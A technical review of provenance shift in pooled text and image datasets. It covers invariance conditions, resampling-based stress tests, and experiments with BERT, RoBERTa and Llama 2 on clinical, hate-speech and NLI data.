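For provenance shift, the gap between independence and invariance turns out not to matter. The condition f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is enough by itself, as Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, show with a short argument. The risk R is the model's expected loss. Let r(y,z) be the average loss on examples with label y from source z. Then

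R = Σ_y P(y) Σ_z P(z|y) r(y,z).

1. P(X|Y,Z) is fixed, so each r(y,z) is the same before and after the shift.
2. Because f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, examples with the same label have the same distribution of losses in every source. So r(y,z) doesn't depend on z and can be written r(y).
3. For each label, the shares P(z|y) sum to one, which leaves R = Σ_y P(y) r(y).

The shift could affect R only through P(z|y), which has dropped out, so the risk is constant if P(Y) is also fixed. These steps don't use counterfactuals or causal direction, which matter only for whether P(X|Y,Z) is fixed and whether a useful predictor can meet the condition.

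A model's risk can be constant and still be high. A model that flags every note meets the condition, and so does the model that uses only capitals.

The result also concerns the average over all sources. Suppose a model flags 90% of drug users and 30% of other patients at both hospitals. When 80% of A's notes and 20% of B's document drug abuse, its accuracy is 86% at A and 74% at B, or 80% overall. If the hospitals' rates swap, overall accuracy stays at 80%, but it falls to 74% at A and rises to 86% at B, so staff at A would reasonably say that the model got worse.

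If P(Y) changes too, the loss for each label still stays the same, but each label's weight in the average loss changes. When hospital A starts sending all its patients, the share of drug users in the pool falls from 50% to 20%, and the accuracy of the same model falls from 80% to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 74%. Weighting the two labels as in training brings it back to 80%, and Makar and D'Amour note that the invariant quantity is a reweighted risk of this kind. The share of flagged notes that document drug abuse also falls, from 75% in training to 43%, so a calibrated score needs updating even if the model never used the source.

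Makar and D'Amour tested the theory on chest X-rays, using the patient's sex in place of the data source. In their training set, 90% of pneumonia patients were women and 90% of healthy patients were men. An ordinary network ranked patients best while that link held, but its rankings got worse quickly as the link changed.

### Proposition 4 and the arrow from source to label

In their Proposition 4, Tan and colleagues apply these ideas to provenance shift. They state that a counterfactually invariant predictor has constant risk under any change in P(Y|Z) that leaves P(Y) unchanged. The proposition covers the anti-causal direction. It also covers the causal direction if the association is purely spurious and the source does not affect the label, written Y(z) = Y(z′).

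Their proof expands the probability of each prediction over labels and sources, then uses f(X) ⊥ Z | Y to remove the source. This shows that the model makes each prediction equally often before and after the shift, but not that the risk is constant, because a model can flag half the notes both times and be right about fewer of them after the shift. The gap is easy to fix, since the same condition also fixes how often each prediction occurs with each label, and the risk depends only on that. The proof also needs P(X|Y,Z) to stay fixed, which their definition of provenance shift leaves out.

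The causal graph poses a harder problem for the proposition. Tan and colleagues define provenance shift on a graph with an arrow from source to label, Z → Y. Fawkes and Evans prove that if changing Z never changes Y, the graph has no such arrow. In the causal direction, the proposition's assumptions therefore rule out the arrow that the definition of provenance shift requires.

A similar problem arises in the anti-causal direction. If the hospital affects whether a patient uses drugs, and drug use affects the note, then the hospital also affects whether the note mentions cocaine. A strictly invariant model would have to ignore that mention whenever moving to another hospital would have changed the patient's drug use. The problem disappears if a common cause or selection links source and label, as in the graphs of Veitch and colleagues, or if X(z) is defined with the label held fixed. Selection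 is the natural reading for a pool of sampled notes, since hospital A's notes document more drug abuse because of which patients A picked, not because being picked caused anyone to use drugs.

Even without the arrow, assuming Y(z) = Y(z′) is too weak. Veitch and colleagues assume that source and label have no common cause, whereas Tan and colleagues assume only that the source doesn't affect the label. Take the graph W → Y ← U → Z, where U is an unobserved common cause. Intervening on the source doesn't change the label, so Tan and colleagues' assumption holds. But this graph belongs to the second row of the table, where an invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z and generally violates f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Tan and colleagues concede in their limitations that f(X) ⊥ Z is the right objective for this graph, though they wrongly describe it as a case where Y(z) ≠ Y(z′). The causal half of Proposition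 4 therefore holds only when selection alone creates the link between source and label.

### Why the two conditions conflict

No useful predictor can satisfy both conditions when the two sources have different label rates, so deciding which condition to impose requires knowing the graph.

Suppose a model flags a share s of drug users' notes and a share t of other patients' notes at both hospitals, so that f(X) ⊥ Z | Y holds. If 80% of the notes at A and 20% at B are about drug users, the model flags 0.8s + 0.2t of A's notes and 0.2s + 0.8t of B's. The difference is 0.6(s − t), which is zero only if the model flags both groups at the same rate, regardless of drug use. Makar and D'Amour prove the general version.

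Even a perfect detector violates f(X) ⊥ Z here, because it flags 80% of the notes at A and 20% at B. A model that flagged 50% at each hospital would miss at least 300 of A's 800 drug users and flag at least 300 of B's 800 drug-free patients, for an error rate of at least 30%. If it makes no other errors and the hospitals' rates of drug use then swap, its error rate drops to 7.5%, so f(X) ⊥ Z doesn't keep the risk constant in this setting either.

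The second row of the table needs a different example. Suppose two websites publish reviews, and the label is whether readers vote a review helpful, so the text causes the label. Half the reviews on each site are detailed. Site A has book reviews and site B has clothing reviews, and readers are more likely to vote book reviews helpful. Product type is then a common cause of site and label.

| | Site A (books) | Site B (clothes) |
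|---|---|---|
| Detailed reviews voted helpful | 90% | 30% |
| Other reviews voted helpful | 70% | 10% |
| All reviews voted helpful | 80% | 20% |
| Share of helpful reviews that are detailed | 56% | 75% |

A model that flags detailed reviews will flag half the reviews on each site, so f(X) ⊥ Z holds. But among helpful reviews, it flags 56% on A and 75% on B, so f(X) ⊥ Z | Y fails. If the sites swap products, the model's accuracy stays at 60%. Training that enforced f(X) ⊥ Z | Y would therefore discourage the model from using a cue that works equally well before and after the swap.

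The swap raises the detailed share of A's helpful reviews from 56% to 75%, so P(X|Y,Z) has changed. The direct proof therefore doesn't apply, and strictly speaking this isn't a provenance shift. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) pairs the same two graphs with the same two conditions.

The causal direction can be debatable. A patient's drug use leads a doctor to write about it, which is anti-causal. But in an annotated corpus, the label comes from someone who read the note, just as a helpfulness vote comes from someone who read the review. If the association between hospital and label is purely spurious and comes only from selection on the label, both directions require f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. If there is an unobserved common cause, they require different conditions, so someone has to decide which direction is correct.

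### Transfer and the worst case

Since useless models can have constant risk, Veitch and colleagues also ask which invariant predictor is best. They call two distributions causally compatible if both follow the same causal graph and have the same P(Y), but differ in the common cause's distribution or in the selection rule. If the training and new distributions are causally compatible, the invariant predictor with the lowest training risk under squared error or log loss is also the best invariant predictor on the new distribution, so finding it requires no data from the new distribution.

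In the anti-causal direction, this follows from Bayes' rule. The best prediction from W is P(Y|W), which is proportional to P(W|Y) × P(Y), and neither factor changes. In the causal direction, the association must be purely spurious, and if there is a common cause, its effect on the label must simply add to W's. The review example satisfies this, since detail adds 20 percentage points on both sites. If detail helped book reviews and hurt clothing reviews, its overall effect would depend on the mix of products, and the training data wouldn't be enough to determine it for a new mix.

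Their minimax result concerns the predictor with the smallest maximum risk over all causally compatible distributions. If the association is purely spurious and every source contains more than one label, the best invariant predictor is also the minimax predictor. The proof starts with a rival predictor that has a lower risk in some distribution because it uses source cues. It then takes the label-source pairs on which the rival does better and flips their labels. A different selection rule can produce a compatible dataset made up of these flipped pairs, and the rival does worse on that dataset.

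This guarantee fails when part of the input depends on the label and source together. In Veitch and colleagues' counterexample, the input is 1 only if both Y and Z are 1. For example, hospital B might print a toxicology line in the notes of drug users, while hospital A never does. The line proves drug use whatever the label rates are, so using it helps in any mix of patients. But an invariant model must ignore it, because the line would be missing if the patient had gone to A.

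### Penalties and text experiments

Veitch and colleagues turn the conditions into training penalties with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions:

MMD(P,Q) = sup over ω in Ω of ( E_P[ω] − E_Q[ω] ).

Ω is a set of smooth functions of bounded size, and the MMD is the largest difference between P and Q in the average value of any function in Ω. With a suitable Ω, the MMD is zero only if P and Q are identical. An estimate of its square is the average similarity between pairs of examples from P, plus the average for pairs from Q, minus twice the average for pairs with one example from each.

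For two sources and two labels, the penalties are

marginal: MMD( P(f(X)|Z=0), P(f(X)|Z=1) )

conditional: Σ_y MMD( P(f(X)|Z=0,Y=y), P(f(X)|Z=1,Y=y) ).

The first penalty is zero when f(X) ⊥ Z, and the second is zero when f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Training minimises the usual log loss plus λ times one of the penalties. The experiments used BERT, a pretrained language model, with values of λ up to 128.

The first experiment tested invariance on individual examples, which requires knowing both X(z) and X(z′). Veitch and colleagues took Amazon clothing reviews and flipped a coin for each one to decide which of two suffixes to add to very common words. Swapping the suffixes gives the exact counterfactual. The label was whether the reviewer gave a high star rating. They resampled the reviews so that label and coin agreed only 30% of the time (a log α of about −0.37), which left 13,315 reviews for training.

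With the conditional penalty, which matches this anti-causal task, swapping the suffixes changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of reviews, compared with at least 2.8% with the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but it greatly reduced accuracy. The conditional penalty therefore produced near-invariance here, although no theorem guarantees it.

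In the next experiments, Z was the sentiment of a review, judged by its stars. In the anti-causal task, the label was whether the product had a "Clothing" tag (157,616 training reviews). In the causal task, the label was whether the review's helpful votes exceeded a threshold (58,393 training reviews), and Veitch and colleagues created the link between sentiment and label by setting different thresholds for positive and negative reviews. They again trained with 30% agreement and then varied the agreement in the test sets.

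Models trained the ordinary way relied on sentiment in both tasks. In the causal task, their accuracy was worse than chance once agreement reached 80% (a log α of +0.6). In each task, the penalty that matched the causal structure gave the most robust accuracy, but somewhat lower accuracy on data like the training set. In the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty, which did not match the causal structure, made models more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives than using no penalty did.

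The last test used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs whose second sentence contains a word like "not" are much more often contradictions than other pairs. The conditional penalty greatly raised worst-group accuracy, where each group is a combination of label and negation, and slightly lowered overall accuracy. The marginal penalty didn't improve on ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model became a useless constant predictor, giving every pair the same label, and its worst-group accuracy was zero.

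These results support the theory's main practical claim, that the penalty has to fit the causal structure. However, none of the experiments used a real data source as Z, and a suffix or a single word is much easier to isolate than a hospital's style.

### What invariance throws away

The toxicology line already shows that invariance can discard good evidence. Veitch and colleagues identify another way this can happen as their main limitation. Their graphs assume that W and the source have no common cause. If hospital A treats younger patients, and younger patients use different drugs, the label cues differ between hospitals for reasons unrelated to writing style. The penalties then remove more information than they should.

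Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) take this objection much further in *When Shift Happens*. On many benchmarks, ordinary training matches or beats methods built for invariance, and it often does better with all available covariates (input variables) than with only those that cause the label. They attribute these results to hidden confounding. An unobserved variable U affects both input and label, and its distribution differs between environments, such as US states, so no relationship between the observed variables has to be stable. They conclude that models should learn relationships specific to each environment and include covariates that carry information about U, even if those covariates don't cause the label.

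In a simulation, the outcome rose with X in every environment but fell with X in the pooled data, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. Linear regression on X and several methods designed for robustness learned the wrong direction. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment recovered the right direction, and adding a proxy for U improved the predictions further.

The theorem behind their conclusion is less convincing. It says that, under hidden confounding, the information the predictions carry about the label equals the information the model's features carry about the label within environments, minus whatever the final classifier fails to use. For that to hold, features must be exactly as informative within environments as in the pooled data. The two hospitals fit the theorem's causal graph, with the hospital as the environment, but don't meet this condition. A keyword that is right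 75% of the time carries 0.19 bits about drug abuse in the pooled data but only 0.12 bits within each hospital. The simulation doesn't depend on the theorem, so its lesson still holds.

The experiments cover eight tabular datasets on subjects such as hospital readmission and food stamps. This is the average accuracy in new environments for three of the five methods tested.

| Method | Causal covariates only | Plus arguably causal ones | All covariates |
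|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees, ordinary training) | 69.92% | 76.72% | 77.00% |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 69.70% | 73.84% | 73.29% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.21% | 62.96% | 64.89% |

Most of the gain for ordinary training comes from the arguably causal covariates. Adding the rest raises XGBoost's score by another 0.28 points and lowers the neural network's by 0.55. The figures are therefore good evidence against keeping only the covariates that are certainly causal, but weak evidence for using every covariate. The datasets also test new environments, where a misleading link may not reverse. According to *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026), Salaudeen and colleagues have argued that many benchmarks favour ordinary training for this reason.

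Veitch and colleagues want to protect against the worst case. They assume that the source is recorded in training, that part of the input is free of its influence, and that the source-label link may change in any way, including a complete reversal. Reddy and colleagues instead want to keep as much predictive information as possible. They assume that the confounder is hidden, that it affects inputs needed for prediction, and that the extra covariates keep their connection to the confounder. A pooled dataset whose label rates come from how each hospital sampled its notes looks more like the situation Veitch and colleagues describe, since hospitals change their sampling.

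In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, Slavutsky and Blei (2026) consider the case where the source affects the label directly, for example because hospitals use different diagnostic criteria. In general, no f(X) can then satisfy Y ⊥ Z | f(X), the condition that many invariance methods aim for. This condition differs from f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, which the 75% keyword satisfies even though its presence means a 92% chance of drug abuse at A and 43% at B. Slavutsky and Blei instead give each environment its own random offset during training and average over the offsets when predicting for a new environment. This targets average performance, so it doesn't protect against a reversal.

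Zuo and Wang work out when an unstable covariate is worth keeping. In their example, the outcome is Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, where C₁ is unobserved. A covariate X = C₁ − C₂ + noise doesn't cause Y but helps to estimate C₁. C₁, C₂ and both noise terms each have variance 1. A fitted model has a mean squared error of 2 using C₂ alone and 1.5 using C₂ and X together. If the mean of C₁ moves by δ after fitting, the errors become 2 + δ² and 1.5 + δ²/4, so X helps even more. If X instead gains extra noise with variance δ², the error using C₂ alone stays at 2 while the error using both rises to 1.5 + δ²/4, so including X does harm once δ² exceeds 2.

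Zuo and Wang propose examining the new inputs before their labels are known and using X only if its variance and correlations suggest that it is still reliable. They also show that this approach is limited because two shifts can have the same effect on the inputs but require opposite decisions about whether to use X.

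## Experiments that change the source-label link by resampling

Few pooled datasets come with a later version in which the hospitals' label rates have changed. Researchers can create such a change from existing data by choosing which notes go into the training set and which into the test set. This changes how many notes in each set come from each combination of label and source, but leaves the notes and their labels unaltered. Landeiro and Culotta introduced this sampling scheme for confounders in general, and Ding developed it for data sources.

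Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 notes from hospitals A and B and uses 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. The validation notes guide choices such as when to stop training, and they have the same proportions as the training notes. The test set can take several forms.

| Notes | Training, log α = −0.6 | Test, link unchanged (−0.6) | Test, no link (0) | Test, link reversed (+0.6) |
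|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, A | 240 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Negative, A | 60 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Positive, B | 60 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Negative, B | 240 | 80 | 50 | 20 |

In every column, half the notes are positive and each hospital supplies half, so P(Y) and P(Z) stay fixed while P(Y|Z) changes. Drawing notes at random within each row also keeps P(X|Y,Z) fixed, so a model that satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | Y has the same overall accuracy in all three test sets, apart from sampling noise.

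The method uses up data quickly, because the scarcest kind of note limits the size of the whole sample. In the example, positive notes from B are the scarcest. Training and validation use 80 of them, and a test set at log α = +1 uses another 91. SHAC has only 371 positive notes from MIMIC, which limits a sample of this design to about 2,170 of SHAC's 4,405 notes. Tan and colleagues used 2,162.

### Ordinary training on six datasets

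Tan and colleagues trained bert-base-uncased, a small version of BERT, with ERM at log α = −0.6 and tested it at values from −1 to +1. For each dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, kept the best, and repeated the training with five random seeds, drawing a new subsample each time. Z is the data source in three of their datasets and an attribute of the patient or text in the other three.

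The last column below shows worst-group accuracy on the test set with the link reversed (log α = +0.6). The groups are the two sources or the two values of the attribute.

| Dataset | Label | Source or attribute | Examples used | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | Drug abuse | UW or MIMIC | 2,162 | 0.83 ± 0.03 |
| MIMIC-Location | Death in hospital | Emergency admission, or referral and normal delivery | 1,697 | 0.37 ± 0.06 |
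| HateSpeech | Hate speech | Text written for a dataset, or forum posts | 6,996 | 0.51 ± 0.05 |
| MIMIC-SubpopBench | Death in hospital | Patient's sex | 3,681 | 0.28 ± 0.02 |
| MultiNLI | Second sentence doesn't follow from the first | Fiction or another genre | 62,120 | 0.36 ± 0.05 |
| CivilComments | Hate speech | Whether the comment mentions Black people | 8,207 | 0.51 ± 0.05 |

A coin flip scores 0.50 on these test sets, and a rule that predicts each source's old majority label scores 0.20. On three of the six datasets, the trained model did worse than a coin flip in its worst group.

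SHAC is the exception, probably because its label cues are strong. A note that documents drug abuse usually mentions a drug, whereas a model predicting death has only notes from the first 48 hours of the hospital stay. This fits the theory that a model relies more on the source when the label cues leave more uncertainty. But the datasets also differ in how easily a model can recognise the source, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label-cue strength.

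A second metric, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), supports this reading. It measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones. A random ranking scores about 0.50 here, because half of the test examples are positive. With the link reversed, the model scored 0.91 on SHAC, 0.69 on HateSpeech and 0.48 on MIMIC-Location. When Tan and colleagues computed AUPRC within each admission route and averaged the two, the MIMIC-Location score rose only to 0.57. The model had learned little about who would die apart from the link with admission route.

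#### Checkpoints

To check whether the model had been more robust earlier in training, Tan and colleagues compared checkpoints saved at regular intervals. Accuracy on data like the training set was high from the start, while accuracy on the reversed test set rose slowly or fell. Even the best checkpoint's accuracy on the reversed test set was far below the accuracy on data like the training set, and nobody could have identified that checkpoint before deployment. The same gap appeared with sex, race and genre.

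That standard is demanding because part of a model's accuracy on training-like data comes from using the source while the link still holds. In the earlier example with the 75% keyword, even a robust model was 5 points less accurate in training than one that used the hospital. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on data without the link. Such models beat ERM on all six reversed test sets.

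The experimenters' choice of settings may also have favoured models that rely on the source. They kept the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data with the same source-label link as the training data. This criterion doesn't penalise predicting from the source alone, because it measures accuracy per source rather than per label-source pair. The experiments don't show whether ordinary training would do better if researchers chose its settings by accuracy on the worst label-source pair.

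#### Accuracy on familiar data

Across many kinds of distribution shift, models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on shifted data. Tan and colleagues found no strong relation between the two, either with real sources or with attributes. Their evidence is weak because they compared five runs of one model with the same settings, but simple arithmetic shows why the relation can fail.

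A note is typical if its label is its source's majority label in training, and an exception otherwise. Typical notes make up 80% of the training data but 20% of the reversed test set.

| | Accuracy on typical notes | Accuracy on exceptions | Before the shift | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 35% | 83% | 47% |
| Model 2 | 86% | 71% | 83% | 74% |

Ordinary validation can't tell these two models apart, while accuracy on the exceptions separates them at once.

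### Why accuracy falls along a nearly straight line

Tan and colleagues found that log α predicted worst-group accuracy far better. A straight line fitted to the results explained 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation (R²) on the three source datasets. They also report a strong linear relation for sex, race and genre.

Most of this is arithmetic. Take a fixed classifier and one source. Let p be the share of positive notes there, a₁ the accuracy on positive notes and a₀ the accuracy on negative notes. Then

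accuracy at the source = p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀ = a₀ + p × (a₁ − a₀).

Because P(X|Y,Z) is fixed, a₁ and a₀ don't change with the shift, so accuracy at each source is exactly linear in p. With P(Y) and P(Z) both at one half, p is α/(1+α) at the source with Z=1 and 1/(1+α) at the other. Plotted against log α, both curves are S-shaped, but they are almost straight where log α is between −1 and +1. A line fitted to one of them over that range has an R² of 0.99, without using any model's predictions.

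As an example, suppose a classifier is right about 95% of the typical notes at each hospital and 60% of the exceptions.

| Test log α | Positive at A | Positive at B | Accuracy at each hospital | Accuracy on the worst label-source pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 91% | 9% | 92% | 60% |
| −0.6 | 80% | 20% | 88% | 60% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 78% | 60% |
| +0.6 | 20% | 80% | 67% | 60% |
| +1 | 9% | 91% | 63% | 60% |

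The classifier's accuracy on each kind of note is the same in every row. Its overall accuracy falls because the test sets contain more of the notes it classifies less accurately. In real experiments, accuracy will differ between the two hospitals, so worst-group accuracy is the lower of the two, and its line can bend where they cross. Small test sets and differences between seeds also add scatter. With 2,162 notes from SHAC, for instance, each test set has only about 216 notes per source.

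The last column is also the best evidence about which groups the toolkit used. Neither Tan and colleagues nor the page of the released software, *A toolkit for addressing confounding effects in text classification problems*, defines them explicitly. Worst-group accuracy fell while that column stayed level, so the groups must be sources. The paper's list of metrics, which includes accuracy per source and the worst of these, is consistent with this.

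A high R² is therefore weak evidence about how networks learn. The slope is more informative because it depends on the difference between a₁ and a₀ at each source, but it can also mislead. The earlier model, which flags 90% of drug users and 30% of other patients at both hospitals, doesn't use the source. Its worst-group accuracy still falls from 80% at log α = 0 to 74% at both −0.6 and +0.6, because it is more accurate on drug users and one hospital then has fewer of them. Comparing mirror-image test sets avoids mistaking this drop for use of the source. The source-blind model scores the same on both, while the classifier in the table drops from 88% to 67%.

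#### Stress tests and monitoring

Tan and colleagues advise practitioners to run this stress test before deployment, fit the line, and then estimate accuracy by monitoring α in incoming data. Running the test and fitting the line is sound advice, but it is simpler to use one labelled test set to measure the accuracy for each of the four label-source pairs. The formula then gives accuracy at each source for any label rates. Resampling is still useful for metrics such as AUPRC, which aren't weighted averages.

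Monitoring α alone can mislead, because α doesn't change when the label rates at both hospitals halve. The fitted line would still predict 88% accuracy, but the classifier in the table would score 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 74% at A. Staff should therefore track the label rate at each source.

Staff also need to know the source and label of some incoming notes, although the toolkit's main set-up assumes that the source is unknown at test time. They could use those labels to count the model's errors directly, but the formula gives a more precise estimate when labels are few. With 50 labelled notes from A, of which about 20% are positive, counting errors gives an accuracy estimate with a standard error of roughly 7 percentage points. Estimating the label rate from the same 50 notes and using the formula reduces this to about 2 points, provided a larger test set has already given precise estimates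 of the pair accuracies.

The formula fails if the notes themselves change, for example when hospital A adopts a new template. So if accuracy on any label-source pair falls by more than sampling noise would explain, that is a sign of something other than provenance shift.

### What resampling leaves out

The toolkit experiments cover two sources and two labels, with the training link between them running in only one direction. Adding sources or labels creates more combinations to fill, and the rarest combination limits the sample size. A continuous confounder, such as pollution, has no fixed set of groups to resample.

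Performance can depend on the direction of the source-label link. Ding trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on SHAC with the link in one direction and then in the other, and tested it each time with the link reversed. AUPRC was 0.91 in one test and 0.82 in the other. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend testing both directions.

The links are also artificial, though not always far from real ones. The raw SHAC pool has a log α of about −0.32, weaker than the −0.6 used in training. In the raw HateSpeech pool, 1,196 of 10,703 forum posts and 18,969 of 41,144 texts written for the other dataset are hate speech, which gives −0.62. A full reversal is more speculative. These experiments measure how much a reversal would hurt a model's performance, but they can't estimate how often reversals happen. MIMIC-Location is even less like data pooled from several hospitals, because both of its "sources"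 are admission routes in a single hospital's database.

*Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) points out that in the most extreme confounding, where a source contributes only one label, there is nothing to resample. In a popular fake-news corpus, all 21,417 real articles come from one news agency and the 23,481 fake ones come from other outlets, so subsampling cannot produce a fake article from the agency. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, therefore changed the topics between training and test, which leaves the link between publisher and label intact.

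### Larger and prompted models

BERT is small by 2026 standards. A larger model might recognise label cues well enough to rely less on the source, but it might also recognise the source better. Ding ran the closest test, comparing RoBERTa (125 million parameters) with a version of Llama 2 (7 billion). Each training set had 800 texts, 400 per source, with five times as many positives in one source as in the other (log α of about ±0.7). The table shows AUPRC on test sets with the link reversed, where a random ranking scores about 0.50. The first dataset, on distorted patterns of thinking, combines patients' text messages with transcribed audio diaries.

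| Dataset | Training log α | RoBERTa | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive distortions | −0.7 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Cognitive distortions | +0.7 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| HateSpeech | −0.7 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| HateSpeech | +0.7 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| SHAC | −0.7 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| SHAC | +0.7 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Llama 2, the larger model, did clearly better than RoBERTa on hate speech and drug abuse, but not on cognitive distortions, where it was barely better than random. A higher score could mean only that Llama 2 is better at the task, so the slope of AUPRC against log α better shows how much a model uses the source. When the models were trained at log α = −0.7, AUPRC on SHAC fell by 0.049 per unit of log α for RoBERTa and by only 0.017 for Llama 2. On cognitive distortions, the drops were almost the same, at 0.211 for RoBERTa and 0.198 for Llama 2.

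RoBERTa and Llama 2 differed in training method as well as size. Ding updated all of RoBERTa's weights but froze nearly all of Llama 2's and trained small added matrices instead, which may itself have limited how much Llama 2 learned about the sources. The share of positive examples also rose from 30% in training to 50% in testing, so the experiment combined a provenance shift with a change in P(Y).

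In an earlier experiment, Ding and colleagues kept the language models fixed and trained a simple classifier on the models' numerical representations of the texts. The classifier's performance depended less on log α with representations from Llama 2 or the smaller Sentence-BERT than with a plain record of which words each text contained. These representations improved robustness without any correction for the source, but they improved performance before the shift on only one of the two datasets.

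A more capable model can also lose more performance when the data shifts. On the fake-news corpus, Verma compared a linear model based on word frequencies with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. DistilBERT did better on familiar topics, but on new topics its average precision, a ranking score much like AUPRC, fell by 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the linear model. This result comes from one corpus and one random seed, and the shift was in topic rather than in the source-label link.

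Other recent studies plant artificial cues in the training data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) covers mathematics, question answering and instruction following, with misleading cues in 10% or 90% of the training examples. Models often, but not always, did worse at the higher rate. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), stronger spurious correlations made fine-tuned models worse at recalling facts and less likely to decline questions about people they had never encountered. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't help. Neither study used data source as the cue, so their results concern shortcuts in general.

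A prompted model that answers from instructions alone has never trained on the pooled labels, so it can't have learned that 80% of hospital A's notes are positive. It can still use associations from its earlier training. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model read social-history notes and wrongly reported drug use in many that documented none. The table gives its false-positive rates.

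| Notes | No examples in the prompt | Three examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mention alcohol use | 66% | 48% |
| No alcohol use | 29% | 12% |
| Mention smoking | 61% | 36% |
| No smoking | 30% | 18% |

The examples reduced errors in every row. They also narrowed the gap between the two kinds of note from 31 to 18 points for smoking, but barely changed the 37-point gap for alcohol. The misleading cue here is part of the patient's history and appears in notes from any hospital, so the result doesn't measure reliance on the source.

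Examples in a prompt could nevertheless create confounding by provenance. If most of the positive examples came from hospital A and most of the negative ones from hospital B, a model could learn the link between hospital and label from the prompt. Resampling would suit testing this well, since a researcher could vary log α in the examples and in the test notes without retraining the model. Published tests like this are hard to find, and the results for Llama 2, a model from 2023, are a poor guide to what current models would do.

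## What real pooled datasets show

In resampling experiments, researchers choose the link between source and label themselves. In a dataset that people pooled for ordinary reasons, the link comes from how each hospital or website selected its cases, and it can be far stronger than a log α of ±0.6. Studies of such datasets support three findings that are easy to confuse:

- A classifier can tell which source an input came from.
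- A model trained to predict the label uses the source to do so.
- The model performs worse once the link between source and label changes.

The first finding doesn't imply the second, because a network can carry information about the hospital that has no effect on its predictions. The second doesn't guarantee the third, because a model with strong label cues may use the source and still keep its accuracy after a shift. To test the first finding, a researcher trains a classifier to predict Z. Testing the second requires evidence about the label model's own predictions, and testing the third requires data in which the same sources have different label rates.

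### Whether models can read the source

The oldest test of the first finding is the "Name That Dataset" experiment in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011). They took 1,000 images from each of 12 object-recognition collections and trained a linear classifier to name the collection each image came from. It was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. Some of this reflects subject matter, since some collections have more street scenes and others more single objects. So they repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five collections, and the classifier still scored 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection tended to show cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

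Torralba and Efros also trained a separate car classifier on each of six image collections. Average precision was 53.4% on images from the classifier's own collection and 27.5% on images from the others. None of these classifiers could have learned a link between collection and label, because each was trained on only one collection. A drop in performance on data from a new source therefore does not by itself show that a model used the source to predict the label.

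Image collections have since grown much larger, partly to make them more representative. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from a large archive of web pages). A network trained on a million images from each correctly classified 84.7% of new images by collection, against 33.3% by chance. With six collections, accuracy was 69.2%, against 17% by chance. Twenty machine-learning researchers, with unlimited time to browse the training images, averaged 45.4% on the three collections.

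As a control, Liu and He drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone. The network could memorise which image belonged to which dataset when there were few images, but it did no better than chance on new ones. In a test more relevant to provenance shift, they trained only a linear classifier on the output of a network that had learned, without labels, from a different collection. The classifier identified the right collection 76.2% of the time, so a network can carry information about sources it was not trained on.

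#### Which cues identify an image collection

Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and shrank them, and accuracy stayed high. They concluded that the network relied on more than low-level traces such as compression. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) disagree. The collections differ in the original size of their images, and resizing them all to 224 × 224 pixels leaves slightly different traces depending on that size.

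To test this, they generated meaningless textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and gave them to three networks trained on the real images. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp. In another experiment, they shrank each image, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences were 88% to 89% accurate, higher than networks trained on the images themselves. Shrinking every image to 112 × 112 pixels before the final resizing cut accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%.

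That is good evidence that resizing traces matter. Saleknia and Sabokrou's other argument, that the collections barely differ in content, is less convincing. They grouped the images by similarity, using features from DINOv2, a network trained to respond similarly to different crops of an image. The groups matched the collections only 46.95% of the time, but a linear classifier trained on the same features scored 66.9%. Grouping picks up the largest differences between images, such as dogs versus buildings, and can miss a smaller difference that is consistent between collections. Ordinary training on labels is more like the linear classifier, because a model can learn to use a small difference if that lowers the loss.

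#### Hospital signatures in tissue images and X-rays

Laboratories stain tissue with different procedures and scan it with different equipment. Pathologists increasingly work with foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many images and reused for many tasks. Such a model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and should give similar images similar embeddings. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten of these models on 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. A simple classifier using embeddings from one of the models, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

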